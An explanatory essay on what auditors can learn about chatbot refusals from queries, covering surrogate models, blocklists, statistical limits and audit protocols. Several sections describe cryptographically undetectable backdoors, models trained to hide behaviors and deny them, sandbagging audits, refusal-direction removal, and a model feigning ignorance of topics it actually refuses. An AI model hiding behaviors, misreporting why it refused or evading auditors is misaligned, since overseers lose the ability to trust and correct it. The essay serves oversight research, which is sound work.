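*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Reuter and Schulze, 2023) was an early attempt to copy a chatbot's refusals using ordinary queries. Reuter and Schulze sent ChatGPT a mix of offensive and harmless prompts and labeled 1,706 replies by hand. They then trained models for two tasks: recognizing a refusal from ChatGPT's reply, and predicting a refusal from the prompt alone.

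The best model, based on Google's BERT, recognized refusals with 96.5% accuracy. Refusals were easy to spot because they contained phrases such as "sorry", "cannot" and "AI language model", so this result is about ChatGPT's writing style rather than its refusal boundary.

To study the boundary, Reuter and Schulze used the recognizer to label ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 questions from the website Quora, then trained a second model to predict those labels from the questions. On 985 other questions with handmade labels, the second model predicted refusals with 75.9% accuracy. This is only about seven percentage points better than always predicting an answer, which would have been right about 69% of the time. ChatGPT had complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, and the sample contained about two sincere questions for every three insincere ones.

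Comparing simple and flexible models did not settle whether ChatGPT reacted mainly to words. A logistic regression on phrases of one to three words scored 73.9%, only about 20 questions behind BERT. The small gap is consistent with this, but both models misclassified about a quarter of the refusals and answers, so neither describes the boundary well.

ChatGPT was more likely to refuse questions that contained "trump", "girls", "muslims" or "stupid", and more likely to answer those that contained "what are". Reuter and Schulze point out that ChatGPT may have avoided controversial figures, or that people may have asked more objectionable questions about them. Minimal pairs could show whether the phrases themselves trigger refusals. A surrogate can also reflect how the auditor writes prompts. One set of prompts used only eight templates, including a request for a poem about murdering a politician,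 so the surrogate gave "murdering" disproportionate weight.

The labels also affected the boundary the models learned. Of the 646 replies that counted as refusals, 346 rejected the prompt outright. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 disputed an assumption in the prompt, and 21 disowned an answer before giving it. An auditor who defined refusal as withholding what the user asked for would have to exclude at least those 21.

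By 2025, researchers had also trained surrogates that imitated the safety filters of commercial chatbots.

### Guessing a system's build from known examples

An auditor can also train a classifier to recognize how a system works. In 2018, Seong Joon Oh and colleagues trained many small image classifiers with known designs, sent them all the same queries and recorded the outputs. They then trained another model to use a new network's outputs to guess its design, including the type of unit and the training algorithm.

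A similar method can recognize known language models. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes LLMmap, a tool that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions, even when the system prompt is unknown. This could help an auditor discover that two access routes serve different models.

To apply the idea to refusals, the auditor could build 100 chatbots with blocklists, 100 with separate classifiers and 100 with learned refusals, then train a model to tell them apart. The model might be right 95% of the time on new chatbots of the same three kinds. But if a commercial product combined a blocklist with a classifier, the model could only label it as one of the three. Adding mixed designs and a "none of these" option would help only with designs similar to those the auditor had thought of. If two designs refuse exactly the same messages, a prediction based on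 refusals alone can depend only on how common each design was among the auditor's examples.

Token probabilities can provide more direct evidence. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the final layers of a language model force its token scores onto a high-dimensional ellipse specific to that model. In tests with open-weight models, the scores for a single token were enough to identify the source. If the scores for the first word of a refusal lie on a model's ellipse, that model almost certainly computed them. A filter that inserts stored text has no such scores to return.

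This test requires the parameters of the model's final layer and an API that returns enough probabilities. The parameters are public for open-weight models, but recovering them from a large commercial model is currently infeasible. The test also can't distinguish a refusal learned in training from one caused by a line in the system prompt, because the same model computes both.

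## What no feasible number of queries can rule out

A chatbot might treat some message the auditor never sent differently from all the others. In several situations, there is proof that no practical number of further queries would reveal this difference. Each proof depends on assumptions, and an auditor can often learn more when a real product doesn't meet them.

### Entries that nobody would guess

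Suppose the blocklist of the Mara Quill chatbot also contains a random string of eight lowercase letters. There are 26^8 such strings, about 209 billion. If the auditor tries a million of them, the chance of finding the right one is about 5 in a million. Near misses don't help, because the chatbot answers a message with seven correct letters just as it answers any other. Each failed guess eliminates a single candidate, as with Angluin's hidden entry made from pairs of words.

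This calculation assumes one guess per message. If the filter looks for the string anywhere in a text and the chatbot accepts messages of 100,000 letters, one message can test nearly 100,000 strings. Covering every possibility would then take about 2.1 million messages, or 24 days at one message per second. For a string of twelve letters, the same method would take about 30,000 years. The test string that Anthropic once published for triggering a refusal contained 64 random-looking characters. Even if each character had only 16 possible values, there would be about 10^77 combinations, so outsiders knew the string only because Anthropic published it.

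Most real entries are easier to find because they concern things people discuss. At least one search platform censored about one in 18 of the Wikipedia names Citizen Lab tested. A good source of candidates can therefore matter far more than the number of queries.

To measure how much such a search misses, researchers need a system whose refusals they already know. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. Their program collected candidate topics from the model and tested each one with six requests. If the model refused at least half of them, the program counted the topic as refused and used it to find more. Within 1,000 prompts, the program found 30 of the 36 topics. (The abstract gives 31, but the counts by category add up to 30.) Asking the model to list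 what it refuses found 28.

The program found every topic under harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. Most of the six topics it missed involved treating the model like a person, for example by sharing a dream or asking for its recommendations. An auditor who looked only for dangerous subjects would probably miss these too. An earlier version failed to detect refusals that depend on the style of a request because it put each topic into a fixed question such as "What do you think of [topic]?"

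The 83% applies to broad topics and probably overstates the share of blocklist entries a similar search would find. "Privacy" is one topic, but a list could contain thousands of names for privacy reasons. A model also can't be expected to name the entries of an external filter that its developers never showed it. Rager and colleagues note that their method finds only what a model can put into words and can't identify the source of a refusal.

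### What a sample without refusals shows

An auditor who finds no refusals can still put an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose the chatbot refuses a share p of the messages from some source. The chance that n random messages from this source produce no refusal is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an auditor who sends 1,000 random messages and sees no refusals can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot refuses fewer than 0.3% (3/1,000) of messages from the same source. After 10,000 messages without a refusal, the limit falls to 0.03%. A chatbot that receives 10 million messages a day could still refuse up to 3,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million messages without a refusal.

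The rule assumes that the auditor draws the messages independently, recognizes every refusal and tests a system that doesn't change. The result also applies only to the population the auditor samples, so a sample of English conversations gives no limit for Turkish ones.

The auditor can choose a narrower source, such as a directory of 10,000 living novelists that includes Quill. With 10,000 questions, the auditor can ask about every novelist in the directory and find every name that an input blocklist always blocks. If Quill's is the only blocked name, 3,000 questions about novelists drawn at random, with replacement, have about a 26% chance of including it. The full check covers only this question and the names in the directory.

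### Machines that remember earlier messages

So far, each message has counted as a separate test, but a chatbot's response can depend on earlier messages, for example if an app becomes stricter after several warnings. Computer scientists describe such a system as a finite-state machine. Its state is whatever it has stored about past inputs, and the state and the next input together determine the output and the new state.

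A combination lock is a simple example. Suppose an app sorts messages into ten kinds and starts refusing everything after one particular sequence of eight kinds. The lock needs only nine states, one for each number of correct steps from zero to eight. Yet there are 10^8 possible sequences, and the app behaves as if the lock didn't exist until the last step is right. Block's lookup table was too large to build, but this lock would take only a few lines of code.

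Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite experiment can identify a machine of unknown size. For any machine and any experiment on it, a different machine would have given the same results, though some further experiment could tell the two apart. For example, if the auditor's longest conversation has 1,000 messages, another machine could behave identically to the one being tested for 1,000 messages and differently at message 1,001.

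If the auditor knows the maximum number of states, a finite set of tests is enough. But that set can be enormous, because each extra state can add a step to the lock and multiply the possible sequences by ten. A small maximum is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, so twenty such variables could multiply it by about a million.

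Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with the assumption that a tester can reach every state by entering one of a set A of known input sequences, followed by at most k more inputs. The number of states in such a machine can grow exponentially with k. Vaandrager and Melse prove that two established ways of generating tests detect every fault in these machines.

For a chatbot, A could be 50 ordinary conversations. With 20 kinds of message and k = 2, the test would try 50 × 20² = 20,000 two-message continuations, plus further messages to tell the resulting states apart. This is large but feasible. The assumption is plausible for accidental faults, which often occur a step or two away from normal use, but a deliberate eight-step lock would violate it.

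The proof also requires each test to start in the same state and the machine to respond consistently. A new conversation isn't a complete reset if the service keeps a record of the account, and a model that samples its words may give different responses from the same state. The auditor would therefore need fresh accounts and repeated tests, and even then the proof's guarantee would not strictly apply.

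### Testing whether a short rule exists

An auditor who can't recover a rule may still want to know whether it is short. Property testing is the study of how to check such general features with few queries. In 2007, Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues, in *Testing for Concise Representations*, described a test for whether an unknown function is an OR of at most s ANDs, the form of a blocklist with s entries. With high probability, the test does two things:

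- It accepts a function that has this form.
- It rejects a function that differs from every such formula on more than a share ε of inputs.

It may accept or reject functions between these cases. The number of queries grows roughly as s⁴/ε² and doesn't depend on input length. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (Bshouty, 2019) reduced this to roughly s/ε. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

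The test can ignore the length of the input because it doesn't need to find long entries. It measures differences over uniformly random inputs, where each feature, such as the presence of a word, has a 50% chance of occurring. An entry that requires k features then matches a fraction 2^−k of inputs, or about one in a million if k is 20, so removing a long entry from the formula changes almost nothing. That leaves only a few features that often matter, and the test checks whether any short rule over that many features fits a sample of results, without identifying the features.

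A blocklist can go undetected in the same way. A list that matches one real message in a million behaves almost identically to no list, so an empty list could also pass Angluin's random checks. A test with ε = 1% might accept that the chatbot follows a short rule even if those rare refusals came from a very complicated learned refusal. Passing the test therefore doesn't show what form rare refusals take.

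If the auditor set ε to one in a million, s/ε for a list of 100 entries would be 100 million queries, before counting the omitted factors. The 2007 method would need on the order of 10^20 queries.

Changing the source of the messages is more practical. Some of Bshouty's tests measure differences over any source from which the tester can draw examples, even if the tester doesn't know how often each example occurs. An auditor could therefore draw variations on messages that the chatbot has already refused, so that perhaps half of them produce refusals. For a monotone list with s entries of at most r words each, the number of queries grows roughly as s²r/ε. With 20 two-word entries and ε = 5%, this formula gives 16,000 queries, before the factors it omits.

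A test of this kind could give evidence against a short blocklist, for example if a classifier adds up small contributions from many words and a list would need thousands of entries to imitate it. The result would hold only for the chosen variations. The chatbot would also have to give the same result each time, or each query would have to be repeated enough to remove most of the randomness.

### Behavior hidden on purpose

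A developer can hide a behavior from testers with a mathematical guarantee that they won't find it through queries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, and a system that either answers or refuses can be treated as a classifier. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge without a secret key. Under that assumption, any training procedure can be altered to produce a model with a planted behavior. Someone with the key can switch the model's decision by making a small change to an input, but a tester who can only send queries can't tell this model from one trained with the unaltered procedure.

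More precisely, let h be the honest model, h̃ the altered one and A any efficient testing program. Write A(h) = 1 if the program reports a planted behavior after querying h. Then

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

Here n is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and the right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The program can choose any queries and base later ones on earlier answers. Even seeing examples of altered inputs would not help it produce new ones.

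The assumption that secure signatures exist is standard. It holds if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also depends on such functions.

A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), proves that planted behavior can remain undetectable even to testers who have the weights, and extends its techniques to language models. The proof needs a stronger assumption, that an encryption-like form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation exists. It also applies only to training procedures that end by scrambling the model in this way.

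In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, however, Kaneko (2026) proved that a defender can approximately recover a hidden rule that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples, if training can teach the model the rule from those examples. The defender runs the same training on a similar set of labeled examples and needs no more of them than the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko could plant and reconstruct an easily learned secret rule but could do neither with a cryptographically hard one.

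Kaneko's result doesn't help an auditor with black-box access, because it assumes that the defender has the weights and already has examples that trigger the behavior. The auditor can't find such examples. The result also doesn't apply when a developer writes the hidden rule directly into the weights.

However, behavior this well hidden can't explain the refusals people normally report. If ordinary messages triggered it with any noticeable frequency, testers could find it by chance. When a user asks about Mara Quill and gets a refusal, the auditor has an example to work from, and the theorem doesn't prevent the auditor from studying it. The theorem does rule out a general assurance, based on queries alone, that a chatbot contains no hidden refusals. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could instead prove that the training ran correctly, but this requires the trainer's cooperation.

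### Providers that change the service or give false reasons

Even without cryptography, a provider can make an audit's results wrong by changing the service during the test. Perplexity's R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's model retrained to remove political refusals, changed in this way. Rager and colleagues found that a quantized copy of its 70-billion-parameter version still refused to explain the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the unquantized copy answered. Perplexity served the quantized copy through its public API for a time. An auditor who tested the API then could have correctly reported a refusal that later users never saw.

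To detect changes to the system during the test, the auditor can repeat a fixed set of questions throughout. If the answers change, results from before and after the change shouldn't be combined. But this method would miss a change that affects only other questions.

A provider can also treat testers differently from other users, since thousands of similar messages from a few accounts are easy to recognize. If the provider sends those accounts to a special version of the chatbot, no number of queries from them will reveal what other users get. Volunteers could check for this by sending a few of the same questions from ordinary accounts, but the check works only if the service doesn't recognize the questions.

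The provider may also give a false reason for a refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin color but blames their white shoes. A rejected visitor can confirm that their shoes are white and that they didn't get in, but neither fact shows that the shoes were the reason.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a person can't tell from a single explanation whether a provider is lying about why it made a decision. The provider can decide using a rule it wants to hide, then find an acceptable rule that gives the same result for that one person and present it as the explanation. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only acceptable information would give that result.

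Several queries can expose the lie if they include an incoherent pair, two cases that are the same in every acceptable respect but get different decisions. If the bouncer lets in someone else with white shoes, the shoes can't have been a sufficient reason. Suppose a chatbot attributes its refusal to name Mara Quill's city to a rule against revealing where novelists live. If it repeatedly names another novelist's city but still refuses to name Quill's, and both cities are equally public knowledge, that rule can't be the whole explanation. The auditor needs to ask each question several times before treating two results as a pair.

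Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard such pairs are to find by training 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated four of the 24 features as information the bank would want to hide: employment, age, foreign status, and a combination of sex and marital status. When they replaced all four with another customer's values, the decision changed in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only the feature for sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

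A tester would need about 107 to 1,704 pairs to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one. They report 160 to 2,555 pairs for that confidence level, but those figures correspond to 99.9%. Testing this many pairs is feasible for many auditors, although a provider could use rate limits to block them. The number needed also depends on how often the hidden information matters. If it affects one case in a million, the auditor again needs millions of queries. Finding no incoherent pair doesn't confirm the stated reason, although a single one would refute it.

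### A chatbot's account of its own refusal

A chatbot's answer to "Why did you refuse?" may not identify the source of the refusal. The bouncer problem concerns a provider that knows the real reason and hides it. A language model's explanation can be wrong even if nobody intends to mislead, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. If an input filter blocked the first question, the model never received it, and its explanation may be just a plausible guess. If the service routed the question elsewhere, the model that explains the refusal may not be the one that refused. A system prompt can also include an instruction not to reveal its contents.

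Rager and colleagues found some direct evidence that these accounts can be unreliable. Asking Tulu-3 what it refuses worked well. But when they repeatedly asked the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, its lists left out the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that their search program found. The model also normally answered as if it knew nothing about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, although other tests showed it had detailed knowledge of them. An auditor who believed those replies would have mistaken a refusal for a gap in the model's knowledge.

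An explanation can still suggest what to test next. If the chatbot says it won't discuss Mara Quill because she is a private person, the auditor can ask about an invented private person and an invented politician with the same name. If it refuses both, privacy is a poor explanation. If it refuses only the private person, the explanation correctly predicted the result, but the test still wouldn't show whether the model or a separate classifier applied that reason.

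## What an auditor without the weights can report

With queries alone, an auditor can report how often the Mara Quill chatbot refuses a question and which words trigger the refusal. The auditor usually needs a signal from the provider or a second way to access the model to report which component refused, and needs documents or testimony to report that the company wanted the refusal. A headline such as "Chatbot has secret list of banned names" combines all of these claims.

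### Seven claims, from easiest to hardest

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can queries alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refused 46 of 50 listed questions | The questions, replies and dates | Yes |
| "Mara Quill" is a minimal trigger in a given message | Repeated tests with parts of the message deleted | Yes |
| The refusals follow a list-like rule | Correct predictions for new messages | Yes, but only for the range tested |
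| An external filter acted | A stop code, an answer in the network traffic that the page hides, or a difference between well-matched access routes | Only if the provider's signals or a second route show it |
| That filter is a blocklist, not a classifier | A code that names a blocklist, or the provider's records | Rarely |
| No hidden list exists | Inspection of every component that can block a message | No |
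| The company intended the refusal | Documents or statements about who added the rule and why | No |

One good example is enough to show that a filter acted. Ruling out a hidden list is harder because an auditor can't test every possible message, and a sample without refusals only puts an upper limit on how common refusals are. It is harder still to establish what a filter was meant to block, since even the list itself can mislead. For example, Weibo's entry for "pot" also blocked "potato", perhaps unintentionally.

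He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, give a formula for which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish. They compare the actual mechanism with the most similar one for which the claim would be false. D* is the average information per trial that separates the two. If the auditor accepts a risk α of making a false claim, the expected number of trials is at least

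ln(1/α) / D*.

Suppose a blocklist refuses a question every time, and the closest alternative is a model that refuses it 90% of the time. Each refusal gives ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, nats of information. With α = 5%, the auditor needs at least 29 tries. This minimum rises as the model refuses more consistently. If the model always refuses, D* is zero and the auditor can't distinguish it from the blocklist with any number of tries.

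The auditor may be able to increase D* by sending a different query, such as a paraphrase. D* stays at zero only if both mechanisms respond identically to everything the auditor can send. He et al. built such a pair from two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without. Their inputs and outputs matched exactly at the delay tested, but recording one internal unit favored the correct network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. A stop code can help in the same way because it carries information from inside the service.

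### What each source predicts

The table assumes that the blocklist and the classifier check the user's message, since output filters give less regular results.

| Test | Blocklist | Separate classifier | System-prompt rule | Learned refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop code | May name a blocklist | May name a policy area | Usually a normal ending | Usually a normal ending |
| Wording across different requests | Same text, or none | Same text, or none | Varies, unless the prompt dictates it | Varies, or one stock sentence |
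| Repeated tries | Same result | Same result | May vary | May vary |
| Name in unrelated text | Refuses | Depends on the score | Depends on how the model reads the rule | Usually answers |
| Harmless context added | Refuses | May answer | May answer | May answer |
| Description without the name | Answers | Depends on the score | Usually refuses if the model recognizes her | Usually refuses |
| API with the auditor's own system prompt | Answers if only the app has the list | Answers if only the app has the classifier | Answers if the rule is in the app's prompt | Refuses |
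| Local copy of the weights, no system prompt | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

A system-prompt rule and a learned refusal give similar results in most rows because the same model writes the refusal in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to change or remove the system prompt, which an API may allow but an app normally doesn't. A blocklist and a classifier that gives nearly all its weight to Quill's name could give the same results in every row except the stop code.

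### A worked example with invented numbers

An auditor can use Bayes' rule to work out how much such results should change their mind. The probabilities below are invented, since nobody has measured them for commercial chatbots. Suppose the auditor considers two explanations, a blocklist containing Quill's name and an ordinary learned refusal about privacy, and initially gives each a 50% probability.

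| Result | Probability with a blocklist | Probability with a learned refusal | Ratio | Blocklist's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses 20 unrelated texts that contain the name | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| It still refuses when the user explains that Quill is a character in the user's own novel | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 96% |
| It answers a question that describes Quill without naming her | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 99% |

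The blocklist's probabilities are below 1 because a real list can have exceptions or include descriptions. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 108 to 1, or a probability of 99.1%.

This calculation treats the tests as independent, and they probably aren't. A model that refuses 20 recipes and shopping lists because they contain "Mara Quill" must depend heavily on the name. Such a model would probably also ignore the added context and answer the description. Suppose that, once the auditor has seen the first result, the learned refusal's other two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7 instead of 0.3 and 0.2. The odds are then

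9 × (0.9/0.8) × (0.8/0.7) ≈ 11.6 to 1,

which is 92%. The last two tests have added very little.

The auditor could instead add a third explanation, a learned model that imitates a list and therefore has the same probabilities as the blocklist in every test. Suppose this imitator gets 10% at the start, leaving 40% for the ordinary learned refusal. Multiplying each starting probability by the probabilities of the three results gives:

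- blocklist: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.324
- imitator: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0648
- ordinary learned refusal: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0024

Dividing by the total gives 83% for the blocklist, 17% for the imitator and less than 1% for the ordinary learned refusal. The tests have nearly eliminated ordinary learned refusal, but the blocklist is still exactly five times as probable as the imitator, and more tests of this kind wouldn't change that ratio. If the auditor had started with 25% for the imitator and 25% for the ordinary learned refusal, the blocklist would end at 66%. The correlation and the imitator describe the same possibility, so the auditor should correct for only one of them.

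A signal from the provider would help much more. Suppose the API returns a code naming a blocklist in half of the cases where a blocklist acted and in one in 1,000 of the others. When the code appears, the probability that a blocklist caused the refusal rises above 99.9%, even with the imitator included.

### A protocol that would stand up to criticism

An auditor who expects the company to dispute the findings could work as follows:

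1. Before the first query, write down the explanations to be tested, the exact messages, the definition of a refusal, and the results that would count against each explanation.
2. Include control messages that the chatbot should answer, and have someone label the replies without knowing which explanation each message tests.
3. Send every message in a new conversation, in random order, with memory features off and from more than one account.
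4. Repeat the tests on several days, together with a fixed set of questions that would reveal a change in the service.
5. Allow for the number of tests, and confirm surprising results with new messages.
6. Save every reply with its time, access route, model name and stop code.

Fixing the judging rules in advance can expose weaknesses that an auditor would otherwise explain away. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra query access to 32 models that predict stroke outcomes. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models and fixed their judging rules before the first audit. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but 60% of the 1,089 problems it reported in a checkable form failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but smaller than the threshold, while 15% of all the checkable reports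 described something the researchers could not find in the model. If they had chosen the threshold afterwards, they could have made the auditor look much more precise.

A technique that works when researchers already know the answer may fail when they don't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team hid models that deliberately underperform and another tried to find them. Several techniques looked promising only after the searchers knew which models were which, and the paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the techniques would have succeeded during the exercise.

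If an auditor compares refusal rates on 421 topics and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about 21 topics will appear to have changed even if none has. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 421, which gives a threshold of about 0.01% per topic. The auditor can also use the first round of tests only to choose topics, then test those again with new messages.

Claims with a cutoff, such as "refuses more than 90% of these questions", need similar care. In tests on components of language models, He and colleagues examined claims that were false by half a percentage point. Estimates from 100 prompts supported these claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. An auditor should claim "more than 90%" only if the whole confidence interval lies above 90%.

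The finding should name the system and the date. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 under a name that doesn't identify a dated version, so it limits its results to the model as Anthropic served it on November 2, 2026. For the Mara Quill chatbot, a defensible finding might read: "Between December 1 and 7, 2026, the web app refused 137 of 140 English messages that contained 'Mara Quill' and 2 of 140 matched messages that did not. A blocklist would explain this, but so would a classifier or a learned refusal that depends on the name."

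### Refusals that change overnight

Most audits describe a system at a single point in time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, which repeats the same tests every two weeks. It prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. It also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can query directly. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

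AI Watchman detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. On pages about Israel's global image, GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose from 20% on August 18 to 60% on September 1. On pages about abortion, GPT-5's refusal rate rose from zero to 20% in the week of September 2, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later.

These percentages come from very few pages. The 20% for abortion represents two pages, and the rise for Israel probably represents four, since a topic normally has ten. Suppose four pages changed from answered to refused and none changed back. If each change was equally likely to go either way, all four would be in the same direction one time in eight. With hundreds of topics and several models, a few jumps like this would occur by chance.

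Dai and colleagues therefore sent four of the pages to GPT-4.1 100 more times each. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page before. If its refusal rate for this page had always been 75%, the chance of no refusals in even four earlier rounds would have been 1 in 256 (0.25^4), which is good evidence that the rate had risen.

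A confirmed jump in the refusal rate shows that the service changed, but doesn't identify the cause. The company could have edited a blocklist, moved a classifier's threshold, rewritten a system prompt or released a new version of the model. When GPT-4.1 became stricter about Israel, the moderation endpoint's results stayed the same, so that classifier is an unlikely cause, but the other causes remain possible. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error with status 400 and a message about limiting access for safety reasons, which is much more direct evidence of an external filter than any change in the refusal rate.

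The timing of GPT-5's new refusals doesn't show a motive either. Dai and colleagues mention a bill against abortion pills, which Texas legislators passed on September 3, as a possible explanation, but say they can only speculate. The refusals already appear in the results for September 2, and a round of queries takes about ten days, which is too long to date a change precisely.

A change in the auditor's method can also produce a jump. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, although it repeated more than 380 pages that were longer than one it had refused for its length. Starting on August 15, Dai and colleagues shortened pages refused for this reason and tried again. Comparing results from before and after that date would mix the change in method with any change in the model, but both increases they highlight came later.

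### Whether auditors need access to the inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries are too weak a basis for serious audits. One reason, which applies directly to refusals, is that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. The paper also argues that auditors have to guess which inputs matter, that explanations based on queries are often wrong, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the answers to those tests without fixing the problem.

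Beyond queries, an auditor could be given white-box access, which covers the model's weights and internal activity, or outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and details of how the company runs the system. For the Mara Quill chatbot, outside-the-box access would probably be more useful, since the auditor could see in the code where each filter sits and find any blocklist in the configuration.

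In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. On this view, finding the cause is the job of the people who will fix it, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. This is fair for some refusal audits. If a chatbot refuses to discuss one ethnic group more often than another, that finding is valid whichever component is responsible. But when a business has built its chatbot on another company's model, deciding who is at fault for a refusal requires knowing which component caused it. The post also describes audits that use a company's historical records, which outsiders with only a chat window don't have.

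*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and states that query results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. For a chatbot, the second claim holds only if the auditor and ordinary users get the same version.

Recent comparisons don't show a consistent advantage for auditors with more access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and to deny it. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58% without access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the model's internal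 state helped with some of the models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions, but made little difference or lowered success on the rest.

However, two of the successful tools would not work in a normal chat app. One supplied the first words of the model's reply, and the other had the model continue raw text without the chat format.

Small networks are easier to audit from outside. In Liu and Yang (2026), *Computation, not weight access*, GPT-6 Astra was as good at finding planted relationships in networks of up to 38,401 weights when it had only their predictions as when it had the weights, as long as it could run calculations. But each query returned a precise number, which gives an auditor more information than an answer or a refusal.

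Other results favor internal access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) changed concepts inside language models and often found substantial bias where tests of inputs and outputs had shown little. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that favor a particular person or organization under narrow conditions. Five query techniques with fixed prompts detected none of these models, even when the auditor knew what activated the behavior. Detection rose only modestly when the auditor also knew whom the model favored.

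### What the weights add

If a model itself generates a refusal, its weights and internal activity can show what the refusal depends on. Earlier research found that refusals in several open models depend on one direction, a pattern in the model's internal numerical state. He and colleagues tested this in five open models that refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of those requests. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The researchers needed only 120 to 200 queries per model to establish that removing a direction stops refusals of more than 90% of harmful requests, but each query involved changing the model's internal state.

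To find the weights responsible for refusals, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a model trained to refuse into a version without that training. They did this for two pairs of models. Copying the MLP weights, which process each token separately, restored far more refusals than copying the attention weights, which combine information across tokens. Layers 8 to 11 were always the most effective group. In one pair, the MLP weights restored 27 of 30 refusals on a standard set of harmful requests, and the attention weights restored 10. The MLP weights in that pair also brought back refusals of 11 of 30 harmless requests, so this experiment did not separate wanted refusals from over-refusal.

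A model's internal activity may also distinguish refusals that look alike. A chatbot might decline to discuss Mara Quill because she is a private person or because it has no information about her. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched questions. Both kinds shifted the model's internal state in similar directions, but the differences became clear in the upper layers. A detector trained on safety refusals correctly recognized 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, while one trained on knowledge refusals correctly recognized only 58% to 63% of the safety cases.

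All these experiments used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also examined only the model, and blocklists, system prompts and separate classifiers are not stored in its weights. An auditor with a complete copy of the weights could prove that the model answers "Who is Mara Quill?" and still not know what stops the answer from reaching the user.

### Cheaper access that would settle the question

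A company could identify the source of most refusals without handing over its model:

| Access | What it would settle | What could remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A label on each refusal that names the component | Which component acted | Whether another component would also have refused |
| A version of the service with the filters off | Whether the model refuses by itself | Which of several filters acted |
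| Filter logs for the auditor's own requests | Which entry or score caused each block | Why the company chose that entry or threshold |
| The blocklist, under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the name is on it | Who asked for the entry, and why |

Google's BLOCKLIST code and Anthropic's policy categories already partly label the source of a refusal, and Anthropic gives approved partners a version of its Mythos models with fewer filters. Labels are probably the easiest addition, since the software must identify which component stops a message anyway. They depend on the company's honesty, but an auditor could check a random sample against the logs.

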